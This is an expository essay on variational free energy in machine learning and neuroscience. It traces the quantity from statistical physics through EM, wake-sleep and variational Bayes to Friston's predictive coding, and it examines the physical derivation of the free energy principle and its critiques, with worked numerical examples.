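# Can the free energy principle yield scalable machine-learning algorithms?

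## Free energy and approximate Bayesian inference

The free energy principle (FEP) is a theory of self-organisation that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed over the past twenty years, first as an account of the brain and later of any system that keeps itself in existence. According to the principle, one can describe a system that persists behind a statistical boundary as minimising a single quantity, variational free energy (VFE). Machine learning researchers were already using this quantity, with the sign reversed and under the name evidence lower bound (ELBO), to fit probabilistic models too large for exact calculation. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* stresses that the principle and these learning algorithms therefore share one objective. The question is whether someone who starts from the principle would arrive at algorithms that work at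 the scale of current machine learning.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) interprets a self-organising system that holds a steady state as implicitly minimising VFE, and so performing approximate Bayesian inference. The mathematics of the objective is ordinary probability theory and does not depend on the physical argument for this interpretation.

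### Why exact inference fails

A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden causes s that supposedly produced them. Modellers usually write it as a product, p(s) p(o|s). The prior p(s) gives the probability of each cause before any data arrive, and the likelihood p(o|s) gives the probability of the observation under each cause. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, use the example of a farmer who cannot see the quality of the soil but can see the crop. Bayes' rule runs such a model backwards, from crop to soil:

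p(s|o) = p(o, s) / p(o), where p(o) = Σ_s p(o, s)

The left-hand side is the posterior, which is what one should believe about the hidden causes given the observation. The denominator is the evidence, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the observation. Its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), is the surprisal, which is measured in nats and is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Dividing by the evidence normalizes the joint distribution into a posterior, and the evidence also serves as a score for the model. "Hidden causes" include both passing states, such as the position of a ball, and lasting parameters, such as the weights of a network.

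The evidence is hard to compute exactly because it is a sum with too many terms. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values. Its evidence has 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe, and a model with 80 parameters is tiny by current standards. The number of terms can also grow exponentially with the number of data points. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) shows that if a model sorts n data points into K clusters, its evidence is a sum over K^n possible assignments. The paper's demonstration sorts 10,000 images into 30 clusters, for which the exact sum has 30^10,000 terms, a number with nearly 15,000 digits.

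Statisticians' older method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Its samples become exact in the limit, but the walk can be very slow. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search for the best approximation within a chosen set of distributions. On the image task, the variational algorithm of Blei and colleagues ran orders of magnitude faster than a modern sampler. But variational inference doesn't guarantee exactness in the limit, because the search can end close to the posterior without reaching it.

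### The free energy and its three forms

Let q(s) be a candidate for the posterior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it lies from the target:

KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)]

Here E_q stands for an average under q. The divergence is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and it changes if they swap places. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. But Bayes' rule gives ln p(s|o) = ln p(o, s) − ln p(o), and the last term does not depend on s, so it comes out of the average:

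KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] + ln p(o)

The average on the right is the variational free energy, F[q]. It contains only the candidate q and the joint distribution, and the modeller has written down both. Since ln p(o) stays the same whatever q is, every reduction in F reduces the divergence by exactly as much. Rearranging the logarithms yields three equivalent expressions:

F[q] = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] (surprisal plus divergence)

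F[q] = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)] (complexity minus accuracy)

F[q] = −E_q[ln p(o, s)] − H[q] (energy minus entropy)

Writing F as surprisal plus divergence shows why it is an upper bound on surprisal, and why its negative is a lower bound on the log evidence. Writing it as complexity minus accuracy shows the learner's trade-off between explaining the data, which raises accuracy, and keeping beliefs close to the prior, which limits complexity. In the last line, H[q] is the entropy of q, a measure of its spread, and the energy is low when q favours causes that have a high joint probability with the observation under the model.

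That last form also explains the name, because it resembles the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. The analogy is formal, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) states plainly that the two are not the same kind of free energy. The entropy in VFE belongs to a belief about the outside world, and minimising VFE increases this entropy while usually reducing the entropy of the system's own internal states. A low VFE is therefore not evidence that a machine uses little power.

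Gottwald and Braun regard free energy as one of many error measures that have the same minimum. De Vries instead cites a 1980 axiomatic result by Shore and Johnson that relative entropy, the negative of F, is the only criterion that updates beliefs consistently under constraints. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because every such measure leads to the exact posterior if q can take any shape. The choice among them matters only when q is restricted. The axioms may not apply in that case, because they treat a constraint as information about the world, whereas an engineer may require q to be Gaussian only for convenience.

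### A two-state example

Let s = 1 mean that a machine has a fault, and let o mean that its warning light is on. The prior probability of a fault is 0.3. The light comes on with probability 0.8 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there is none. The joint probabilities are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the evidence is 0.38. The posterior probability of a fault is 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632, and the surprisal is −ln 0.38 = 0.968 nats.

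Now suppose q stays at the prior regardless of the light. Complexity is then zero, and F equals the negative accuracy, −(0.3 ln 0.8 + 0.7 ln 0.2) = 1.194. This exceeds the surprisal by 0.226, which matches the divergence from the posterior computed directly, 0.3 ln(0.3/0.632) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.368). The values for other candidates are as follows (last digits differ slightly through rounding).

| q(s = 1) | Complexity | Accuracy | Energy | Entropy | F | Divergence from posterior |
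|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (prior) | 0 | −1.194 | 1.804 | 0.611 | 1.194 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | −0.916 | 1.697 | 0.693 | 1.003 | 0.036 |
| 0.632 (posterior) | 0.234 | −0.734 | 1.626 | 0.658 | 0.968 | 0 |
| 1 (certainty) | 1.204 | −0.223 | 1.427 | 0 | 1.427 | 0.460 |

Certainty that there is a fault has the best accuracy and the lowest energy in the table, but it has the worst F, worse even than a belief formed without considering the light. Without the entropy term, the search would always select that last row.

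### Inference, learning and model selection

The steps so far have been inference, which adjusts q while the model stays fixed. Learning changes the model's parameters, usually written θ, and can lower the surprisal itself. In the example, let θ be the prior probability of a fault. With q held at 0.632, setting θ to 0.632 minimises F, reducing complexity to zero and F from 0.968 to 0.734. A second round of inference under the new prior moves the posterior to 0.873 and lowers F to 0.547, the surprisal under the revised model.

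This alternation is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a classical statistical method. Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, derives variational inference as a substitute for the algorithm's first step in models whose posterior is intractable. Exact posteriors guarantee that the evidence never falls from one round to the next, but approximate ones guarantee only that the bound improves. In the example, further rounds on the same single observation push θ towards 1, meaning a machine that is always broken, because no term penalises changes to θ. A fully Bayesian treatment gives θ a prior and extends q to cover it. Chen notes that the best-known neural-network applications of variational inference instead use a single best estimate of θ.

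Model selection compares whole models by their evidence. De Vries considers seven coin tosses with four heads and two models, one with a firm prior belief that the coin is biased towards tails (mean 0.17) and one with a looser prior (mean 0.38). Their evidence is about 0.00046 and 0.0048, so the looser model has about ten times as much. When the evidence cannot be computed, free energy is used in its place. Zeidman, Friston and Parr (2023), in *A primer on Variational Laplace (VL)*, simulated measurements whose first half was noisier than the second, then fitted models with one, two and three separate noise levels. They define free energy with the opposite sign, as in much of neuroimaging, so that higher is better. The models scored −18.21, 39.61 and 14.32, respectively. The two-level model, which had generated the data, beat the more flexible three-level model by about 25 nats because the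 complexity term penalised flexibility that was not needed to explain the data.

Blei and colleagues warn that this practice sometimes works but lacks a theoretical justification. The gap between bound and evidence can differ from model to model, so a good model with a loose bound may score lower than a worse one with a tight bound. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) supplies part of the missing theory for one common type of approximation. It proposes the ELBO as a replacement for the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters. De Vries argues that the divergence should count against a model, because a model that nobody can invert well is less useful in practice. That argument is reasonable, but De Vries also treats the divergence as a measure of how much computation inference requires. The divergence measures misfit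 in nats, not time or energy, so even a slow algorithm has a divergence of zero if it reaches the exact posterior.

### Choosing the family of approximations

If q can be any distribution, the search leads to the exact posterior and may be as hard as computing the original sum. Variational methods reduce the computation by restricting q to a tractable set, called the variational family, or by splitting the search into easier steps.

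The mean-field family does both. It treats the hidden causes as independent, so that q(s) = q₁(s₁) q₂(s₂) … q_m(s_m). The name comes from physics, where, as *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) recounts, a single averaged effect stands in for the many interactions that act on one particle. The algorithm known as coordinate ascent improves one factor at a time while the others stay fixed. The best q_j satisfies

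ln q_j(s_j) = E[ln p(o, s)] + constant

with the average taken over all the other factors. Each update lowers F or leaves it unchanged, and the procedure stops at a local optimum that depends on where it began.

Treating hidden causes as independent makes the approximate posterior overconfident when the causes are in fact correlated. Suppose the true posterior over two causes is Gaussian, with variance 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation finds the right means but gives each cause a variance of only 0.19. This happens because the KL divergence, in the direction used here, penalises q heavily for placing probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing places where the posterior has some. Blei and colleagues find this overconfidence acceptable for many predictive tasks. It is more worrying in an agent that uses its uncertainty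 to decide what to explore. Gottwald and Braun add that mean field is of limited use in sequential settings, where each state depends on the one before. Families of distributions that keep some of the dependencies are more accurate but harder to optimise.

Another common choice is a Gaussian. One can fit its mean and covariance by minimising F, or use the Laplace approximation, which places the mean μ at the peak of the joint distribution and reads the covariance Σ off the curvature there. For n unknowns the free energy then becomes

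F ≈ −ln p(o, μ) − ½ ln|Σ| − (n/2) ln 2π

When the model's noise is also Gaussian, the first term is largely a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of its variance). Inference then means adjusting μ to minimise these errors. Predictive coding uses this form, and *Predictive Coding* (2021) shows that a point estimate leads to the same objective, apart from an entropy term that does not affect the optimisation. However, a single-peaked approximation cannot represent a posterior with several peaks. The approximate F also no longer bounds the surprisal, although *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* still finds it a very useful criterion for comparing models. A full covariance matrix over one million weights has about 5 × 10^11 distinct entries, so large models have to use a diagonal matrix or some other reduced form.

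### Amortised inference

Every data point has its own hidden causes and so needs its own q. Chen describes the resulting nested loop, which optimises q separately for each of n data points at the current θ, takes one step in θ, and then starts again because the change in θ has made all the fitted distributions out of date. Amortised inference replaces the inner loop with a network, with weights φ, that takes an observation and outputs the parameters of q. Training adjusts φ and θ together on the same objective. Inferring q for a new observation then takes a single pass through the network.

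According to Chen, efficient gradient-based training requires two conditions. The log joint probability must be differentiable in θ and in the hidden causes, and a sample from q must be expressible as a smooth function of q's parameters and independent noise, for instance mean plus standard deviation times noise. Neural networks meet the first condition, and backpropagation, the standard method of passing derivatives backwards through the layers, computes the gradients. Minimising free energy is therefore compatible with backpropagation. The objective does not specify how to carry out the minimisation, so anyone who wants the FEP to yield an alternative to backpropagation needs a separate argument about that.

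Amortisation adds its own error. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total divergence from the posterior into an approximation gap and an amortisation gap. The approximation gap remains even for the best member of the variational family, while the amortisation gap arises because the network does not output that best member. A richer family narrows the approximation gap, and further optimisation on each data point narrows the amortisation gap.

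*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) works out when the amortisation gap can disappear. A network that sees one observation at a time must assign the same approximate posterior to identical observations, whereas separate fitting can assign them different ones. In simple hierarchical models, where each observation has its own hidden cause and only global parameters link them, the gap can close despite this restriction. In one linear example, three variational parameters are enough for any number of data points. In a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the previous one, the gap generally remains even if the network receives more of the data as input. This matters for agents because a hidden Markov model is the basic description of a world that changes over time. In the experiments, a sufficiently expressive network often converged faster than separate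 fitting, though on some problems the outcome depended much more on the random seed.

Iterative inference refines q separately for each observation, which can close much of the gap but requires repeated computation. Predictive coding is an example. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) also describes hybrids, including networks that learn to predict the next update to q instead of q itself.

### What "scalable" means

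A learning algorithm is scalable if its performance keeps improving as data, model size and compute grow, and each step remains practical to compute. Many methods meet only one of these conditions. Coordinate ascent in its basic form passes through the whole data set before it updates the global parameters, so each new data point adds to the compute needed per step. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012) builds on this method to derive a version that uses random samples of the data instead. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix becomes impractical as the model grows. Other algorithms have steps that need little compute but may stop benefiting from extra compute once the network is more than a few layers deep. Speed on a small problem is weak evidence for or against scalability. A proof that an algorithm minimises free energy is also weak evidence, because an algorithm that takes ten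 steps and one that takes ten billion can reach the same minimum.

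## How machine learning came to minimise free energy before the principle

Variational free energy came into machine learning from statistical physics, and researchers were fitting neural networks with it about ten years before Friston applied it to the brain. They were trying to solve practical problems, such as fitting statistical models with unobserved variables and stopping networks from memorising their training data, and none of them started from a theory of how living systems persist.

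### A bound from statistical physics

Physicists met the intractable sum first. Suppose a system at temperature 1 has states s with energies U(s). In equilibrium it occupies each state with the Boltzmann probability e^(−U(s))/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of e^(−U(s)) over all states. The system's free energy is −ln Z, and for a large number of interacting particles nobody can add up Z. But any trial distribution q gives an upper bound:

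E_q[U(s)] − H[q] ≥ −ln Z

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the Boltzmann distribution. The variational principle goes back to Josiah Willard Gibbs at the start of the twentieth century, and Nikolay Bogoliubov and Richard Feynman turned it into a practical method in the 1950s. The physicist picks a simpler system whose averages are easy to compute, then adjusts it to minimise the bound.

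A small example is a pair of magnetic spins, each +1 or −1, with energy −s₁s₂, which is lower when the spins agree. The exact free energy is −1.820, and the best trial distribution that treats the spins as independent gives −1.386. The difference of 0.434 nats comes from ignoring the correlation between the spins.

Relabelling the terms makes this inequality apply to inference. If the energy of a hidden cause s is −ln p(o, s), then Z is the evidence, the Boltzmann distribution is the posterior, and the left-hand side of the inequality is F[q].

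### Description length and noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp arrived at the same quantity through data compression in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, while looking for a way to stop networks from overfitting. They imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, which lets the receiver reconstruct the outputs exactly. The best network is the one with the shortest total message. Precise weights take many bits to send, so each weight becomes a Gaussian distribution Q with a learned mean and variance. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior P.

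The cost of such a noisy weight follows from the "bits back" argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, and transmits it at a cost of −ln P(w) plus a constant for rounding. Once the receiver has reconstructed the outputs, he can run the same learning algorithm, recover Q, and work out which random bits selected w. Those bits are worth −ln Q(w) plus the same constant, and they have travelled for free, so they come off the bill. On average the weight costs

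E_Q[ln Q(w) − ln P(w)] = KL[Q ‖ P]

If P is a standard Gaussian, a weight with mean 0.5 takes 4.23 nats to send when its standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.44 nats when its standard deviation is 0.5. Adding noise to a weight shortens its code but lengthens the code for the network's errors, and training balances the two. The total code length is complexity minus accuracy, with the weights as the hidden causes. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the coding argument back to Wallace in 1990 and use it to interpret the objective of variational Bayes as a code length.

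Hinton and van Camp tried the method on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. Their network had 521 weights and biases but only 105 training cases. They measured its squared error relative to the error from always guessing the mean. Without any penalty on the weights, the relative error was 0.967, almost no better than guessing the mean. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it to 0.317, and the noisy-weight method reduced it to 0.286.

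In the same experiment, when the full penalty applied from the beginning, the optimiser quickly removed nearly all the information from the weights and got stuck there, so the penalty had to rise gradually from 5 per cent of its proper value. Yet that uninformative solution, with a relative error of about 1, had the lowest total description length of all. Hinton and van Camp call this "a serious embarrassment" either for the description-length principle or for their way of describing the weights. The useful network was only a local optimum, which a better optimiser would have left for the uninformative solution. One of the first neural networks trained on this objective thus already showed the problem that Blei and colleagues warn about, that a lower free energy need not mean a better model.

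### Expectation-maximisation as descent on free energy

In statistics, free-energy minimisation grew out of work on models with missing data. Dempster and colleagues named the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data* (1977). The algorithm alternates between an E-step, which does inference, and an M-step, which does learning. In *A View of the EM Algorithm* (1998), which they had drafted by February 1993, Neal and Hinton showed that both steps optimise the same function of q and θ, the negative of a free energy.

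For example, we can fit a mixture of two Gaussians to four observations: −2, −1, 1 and 2. In the model, each observation comes from one of the two Gaussians, chosen with equal probability, and both have variance 1. The hidden cause of an observation is the Gaussian that produced it, and the parameters are the two means, which start at −0.5 and 0.5.

The E-step uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability r that each observation belongs to the right-hand component. For the observation at 1, the ratio of the right-hand component's density to the left-hand component's is 0.882 to 0.325, so r = 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.325) = 0.731. The M-step moves each component's mean to the average of the observations, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to that component. The right-hand mean becomes (0.881 × 2 + 0.731 × 1 − 0.269 × 1 − 0.119 × 2) / 2 = 0.993, and by symmetry the left-hand mean becomes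 −0.993.

| Stage | Means | r for the observation at 1 | r for the observation at 2 | F (all four observations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.176 |
| First E-step | ±0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 8.068 |
| First M-step | ±0.993 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 7.583 |
| Second E-step | ±0.993 | 0.879 | 0.981 | 7.168 |
| Second M-step | ±1.342 | 0.879 | 0.981 | 6.924 |
| Limit | ±1.441 | 0.947 | 0.997 | 6.840 |

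Neither step can raise F. The E-step holds θ fixed, which fixes the surprisal, and reduces the divergence to zero by setting q to the posterior. The M-step holds q fixed, which fixes its entropy, and chooses the θ with the lowest average energy. The surprisal cannot rise over a full round either, because it equals F after the E-step, the M-step cannot raise F, and the new surprisal cannot exceed the new F.

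Neal and Hinton used this view to justify algorithms that the older theory did not cover. F is a sum over observations, each with its own q, so one can update q for a single observation and refit the parameters at once without ever raising F. In their test on a mixture problem, this incremental version converged faster than the standard one. They also describe a sparse variant, which saves work when most causes have very little probability for a given observation. Both variants reduce the computation needed before each change to the parameters. Thinking in terms of free energy did lead to faster algorithms here, although this free energy was a device for analysing a statistical procedure.

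### The Helmholtz machine and wake-sleep

The E-step needs the exact posterior, which is intractable to compute in a network with several layers of hidden units. In 1995 Peter Dayan, Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel proposed the Helmholtz machine, which pairs a generative network with a second network that computes an approximate posterior directly from the observation. This approach was later called amortised inference. The machine's name refers to both the Helmholtz free energy and Hermann von Helmholtz's theory that perception is unconscious inference. Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, describe a way to train such a machine by updating each connection using only information available at its two ends.

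The units are binary and random. Recognition weights carry activity upwards from the data, and generative weights carry it downwards from the top layer. Training alternates between two phases of two steps each:

1. Wake, sampling. Present a real observation and sample the hidden layers upwards, using the recognition weights.
2. Wake, learning. Change each generative weight, from unit k to unit j in the layer below, by Δw = ε s_k (s_j − p_j). Here s is a unit's state, p_j is the probability with which the generative weights would have turned unit j on, and ε is a small learning rate.
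3. Sleep, sampling. Turn off the recognition weights and sample downwards from the top layer. The result is a "fantasy", an invented observation whose hidden causes are known.
4. Sleep, learning. Change each recognition weight, from unit j up to unit k, by Δw = ε s_j (s_k − q_k), where q_k is the probability with which the recognition weights would have turned unit k on.

Step 2 is true stochastic descent on F, because with q held fixed only the energy can change, and the rule follows the energy's gradient on average. Step 4 departs from F in two ways. It trains the recognition weights on fantasies, which look nothing like the real data early in learning. It also swaps the arguments of the divergence, minimising KL[p(s|o) ‖ q(s)] instead of KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)].

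The swap alone can increase F. In the earlier example of a Gaussian posterior with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field q has variances of 0.19. The swapped divergence is lowest when both variances are 1, which matches the true variances but makes F 2.60 nats higher. The algorithm therefore loses the E-step's guarantee, and Hinton and colleagues accept that it has to be judged on its performance. They find that the problem is mitigated because the wake phase favours generative models whose posteriors are close to factorised, which the recognition network can represent. After training on a toy problem with images of bars, the remaining divergence was only 0.08 bits.

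The algorithm did well for its time on handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained one network per digit on 700 binary images each, and classified a new image by choosing the network that gave it the shortest description. The error rate was 4.8 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for nearest-neighbour classification and 5.6 per cent at best for a supervised network trained by backpropagation, even though the supervised network's settings were tuned on the test data. So a local learning rule derived from free energy had beaten backpropagation on a benchmark by 1995. But the comparison provides little evidence about larger problems, because the images were 8 pixels by 8 and ten generative networks were competing with a single classifier that had one hidden layer.

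### Variational Bayes as a general method

By the late 1990s the separate constructions had become one method. In 1996, Lawrence Saul, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan derived a mean-field bound for networks of binary units, with no restrictions on how the units connect. In 1999, they and Zoubin Ghahramani presented variational approximation as a general approach to graphical models, which represent variables and their dependencies as a graph.

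Hagai Attias then extended q to cover parameters as well as hidden causes, and Matthew Beal worked out the scheme for a broad class of models in his 2003 thesis at University College London. The E-step computes q(s) by averaging the log joint probability over q(θ), and the M-step computes q(θ) by averaging over q(s) and adding the log prior. This combines Neal and Hinton's treatment of hidden variables with the penalty that Hinton and van Camp had put on the weights. The penalty matters even for small mixtures, because when ordinary EM fits the variances, one Gaussian can shrink onto a single observation and F falls without limit. A proper prior over the parameters prevents this, because the negative of F can then never exceed a finite log evidence.

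### What Friston took over

Friston, who worked at the same university, was using these tools to analyse brain scans when he began proposing, in papers from about 2002, that the brain might work this way too. *A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) describes inference and learning as the two steps of EM. The E-step is a fast change in neuronal activity, which encodes the most likely cause of a sensory input. The M-step is a slow change in connection strengths, which encode θ. Both steps optimise the same free energy.

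To make this look like something neurons could do, Friston assumes Gaussian noise and replaces q by a single point. In the notation used so far, and leaving out constants, the objective is then

F ≈ ½ ε_oᵀ Σ_o⁻¹ ε_o + ½ ε_sᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ ε_s + ½ ln|Σ_o| + ½ ln|Σ_s|

where ε_o is the difference between the input and its prediction, ε_s is the difference between the inferred cause and its prior expectation, and the Σ are the covariances of the two errors. Stacking such models puts each level in the position of a prior for the level below. Predictions travel down the hierarchy and errors travel up. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, describes the framework as an extension of Rao and Ballard's earlier predictive coding model.

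Friston dropped two features of the Helmholtz machine. The first was the trained recognition network. Friston argues that when causes interact, as when one object hides another, the generative process may have no inverse for such a network to learn. In his account, the brain has to search for the causes of each new input, so inference is iterative instead of amortised. The second was the entropy of q, which disappears when q is a point. Hinton and colleagues had warned against this simplification. If two alternative descriptions are each 4 bits long, picking between them at random reduces the effective length to 3 bits, so the best q does not put all its probability on the shortest description. Friston later brought back some uncertainty through the Laplace approximation.

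Friston openly and repeatedly acknowledges the machine-learning work. He quotes the wake-sleep paper on the aim of generative models, cites Dempster and colleagues for EM, and thanks Dayan for helping to develop the ideas. In *Cortical circuits for perceptual inference*, Friston and Kiebel (2009) attribute the free-energy bound to Feynman, to Hinton and van Camp, to the physicist David MacKay, and to Neal and Hinton, alongside Friston's own papers.

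The biological claim was new, and it needs biological evidence. In one experiment Friston reports, a tone played every two seconds for fifteen minutes, with one tone in five at a different pitch, while 128 scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response. Four models of the underlying circuit differed in which connections could change between common and rare tones. The model in which forward, backward and lateral connections all changed had the highest approximate log evidence, by a margin of 27.9. This strongly supports that wiring diagram over the other three, but it does not test whether neurons minimise free energy, because the free energy in this analysis is part of the experimenter's statistical method. Friston does not assign the modelled cell populations any role in predictive coding.

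### What Friston added: continuous time and action

The models of the 1990s mostly dealt with static data such as images. Friston and Kiebel assume instead that the brain models the world as a dynamic system, and derive equations for neuronal activity that follows a changing input. The mathematical device is a set of generalised coordinates, in which the estimate of a hidden state includes its current value, its velocity, its acceleration and so on, written together as μ̃. Sensory input gets the same treatment. Friston and his colleagues developed this into an algorithm called generalised filtering, published in 2010, in which

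dμ̃/dt = Dμ̃ − ∂F/∂μ̃

The operator D shifts every entry up by one place, so the estimated velocity drives the estimated position and the estimated acceleration drives the estimated velocity. The second term is ordinary gradient descent on F.

The first term removes a lag. Suppose an object moves at one unit per second and an estimate follows it by plain gradient descent, moving at 2 units per second for each unit of error. The estimate settles 0.5 units behind, because it moves only while there is an error to correct. Generalised coordinates add an estimate of the velocity, so the position estimate keeps moving with the object after the error falls to zero. Generalised filtering also treats parameters as states that change very slowly, so it can estimate states and parameters together as data arrive, without the mean-field assumption that they are independent.

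Despite these gains, generalised filtering has limited uses. The noise must be smooth enough to have derivatives, whereas classical filters such as the Kalman filter usually assume noise that is uncorrelated over time. Tracking six orders of motion also multiplies the number of state variables by six and the entries of a full covariance matrix by 36. The method is a poor fit for text, because a sequence of words has no velocity. It suits smooth physical signals described by a few well-understood equations, as in much of neuroimaging but not in most large-scale machine learning.

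Action was the larger departure from variational inference, which takes the observation as given, because an organism can change what it observes. When F is written as complexity minus accuracy, the observation appears only in the accuracy term, so action lowers F by making observations match predictions. By 2009 Friston was proposing that movement works this way, with the brain predicting the sensations of a moved arm and reflexes moving the arm to cancel the resulting prediction errors.

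Whether minimising free energy through action leads to anything useful depends on what the generative model predicts and on whether it represents the effects of the action itself. In the warning-light example from the previous section, a mechanic who keeps to the prior belief, a 0.3 probability of a fault, has an F of 1.194 while the light is on. If he disconnects the bulb and his model doesn't account for this, F drops to 0.639 even though the machine hasn't changed.

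### The order of discovery

The learning objective preceded the principle by about a decade, and the researchers who developed EM, recognition networks and variational Bayes all arrived at it without the principle. A later theory can explain why an earlier method works, so this history doesn't show that the principle is wrong. But it does affect what counts as evidence for the principle. The success of a method that maximises the ELBO cannot be credited to the principle, because the method's inventors did not use it and the objective was borrowed from their field.

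The principle can be credited only with algorithms that came out of the free-energy literature itself. Up to 2010, these included variational filtering in generalised coordinates, hierarchical predictive coding interpreted as EM with learned error covariances, and control by descent on the same F that drives perception. Scoring plans by expected free energy came later. Friston conceded in 2010 that if the principle mainly integrated established theories, it would probably change little, and he looked to engineering and robotics, among other fields, for applications. By then he was also giving the principle a different foundation in the physics of systems that keep their form in a changing environment.

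## From self-organisation to inference: what the principle derives and what it leaves open

The machine-learning work described so far starts from a generative model that someone has written down, whereas Friston's physical argument starts from a system that keeps its form in a noisy environment. If this argument determined the system's model and its method of minimising free energy, engineers could derive learning algorithms from physics.

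### The derivation

De Vries gives a compact version of the argument. As before, s stands for the hidden states of the environment and o for what the system senses. The argument also uses a for the active states, through which the system changes its environment, and μ for the system's internal states. The full state is z = (s, o, a, μ).

1. Noisy dynamics. The full state follows a Langevin equation, dz/dt = f(z) + ω. The flow f(z) gives the average direction and speed of change from each state, and ω is Gaussian noise with covariance 2Γ.
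2. A steady state. The probability density p(z) stays the same over time, although the state itself keeps moving. This is how the argument expresses persistence: the system keeps returning to a limited range of states. The steady state need not be an equilibrium. A living cell consumes energy all the time and still keeps its form.
3. A Markov blanket. Given o and a, the external states s and the internal states μ are independent of each other. The sensory and active states together form the blanket.
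4. The Helmholtz decomposition. Steps 1 and 2 imply that the flow has the form f(z) = (Γ + Q)∇ ln p(z). The gradient ∇ ln p(z) points towards more probable states, and the Γ part of the flow climbs in that direction, which offsets the scattering effect of the noise. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, so its part of the flow moves at right angles to the gradient. It circulates among equally probable states and leaves the density unchanged.
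5. Restriction to the system. The blanket lets the environment affect μ and a only through o and a. Averaging over s and setting the circulation aside gives dμ/dt ∝ ∇_μ ln p(o, a, μ) and da/dt ∝ ∇_a ln p(o, a, μ). Internal and active states therefore tend to climb the log steady-state density, which means that they tend to reduce the surprisal −ln p(o, a, μ).
6. The reading as inference. Assign to every internal state μ a distribution q_μ(s) over states of the environment. This distribution has a variational free energy, and one can now describe the changes in μ as perception.

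Steps 1 to 3 are assumptions, steps 4 and 5 are deductions, and step 6 is an interpretation. De Vries writes that this interpretation is "not forced by the dynamics themselves", since the equations in step 5 already specify how the system moves. The map from μ to q is also not unique. One engineer might read the internal states as the mean of a Gaussian, and another might read them as its mean and covariance. De Vries calls this choice a design decision when the agent is artificial. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston likewise points out that the founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to".

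A one-variable example shows the limits of these deductions. Suppose a body's temperature x drifts back towards 37°C with flow f(x) = −0.5(x − 37) degrees per hour, and the noise strength Γ is 0.02. The steady-state density is then a Gaussian with mean 37 and variance 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. At 37.4°C the gradient of its logarithm is −0.4/0.04 = −10, and multiplying by Γ gives −0.2 degrees per hour, which is the original flow at that temperature. Saying that the temperature climbs its log density is therefore another way of saying that it returns to 37°C. We cannot tell from this whether the body sweats, shivers or moves into the shade. The density does not determine the speed of the return either. A second body with ten times the flow and ten times the noise strength has the same steady-state density but recovers from a fever ten times as fast.

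De Vries also describes a way to derive the free energy principle without its physical postulates. In 2025 Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead replaced them with Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum caliber, which selects the probability distribution over whole histories that assumes the least beyond what is known about them. They kept the Markov blanket and reached the same conclusion. In this derivation the free energy principle is a rule for modelling systems, so it is even less likely to explain how a particular system computes.

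### Gaps in the argument

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) teaches the derivation and directs critical readers to a long appendix on its assumptions and the disputes about them. Several of these disputes began with *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020), which checked the version Friston published in 2013 step by step.

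Their first finding is that the literature contains two definitions of a Markov blanket. Friston's 2013 paper defines it by influence, requiring that external and internal states never act on each other directly. Later papers define it by statistical independence, as in step 3. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, four variables, one of each kind, influence one another linearly, with no direct influence between the external and internal variables. According to their figures, these two variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 after one accounts for the blanket. The correlation remains because past values of the blanket variables affected both sides, and the present values do not record them. In another example, the independence holds exactly even though weak influences cross the blanket.

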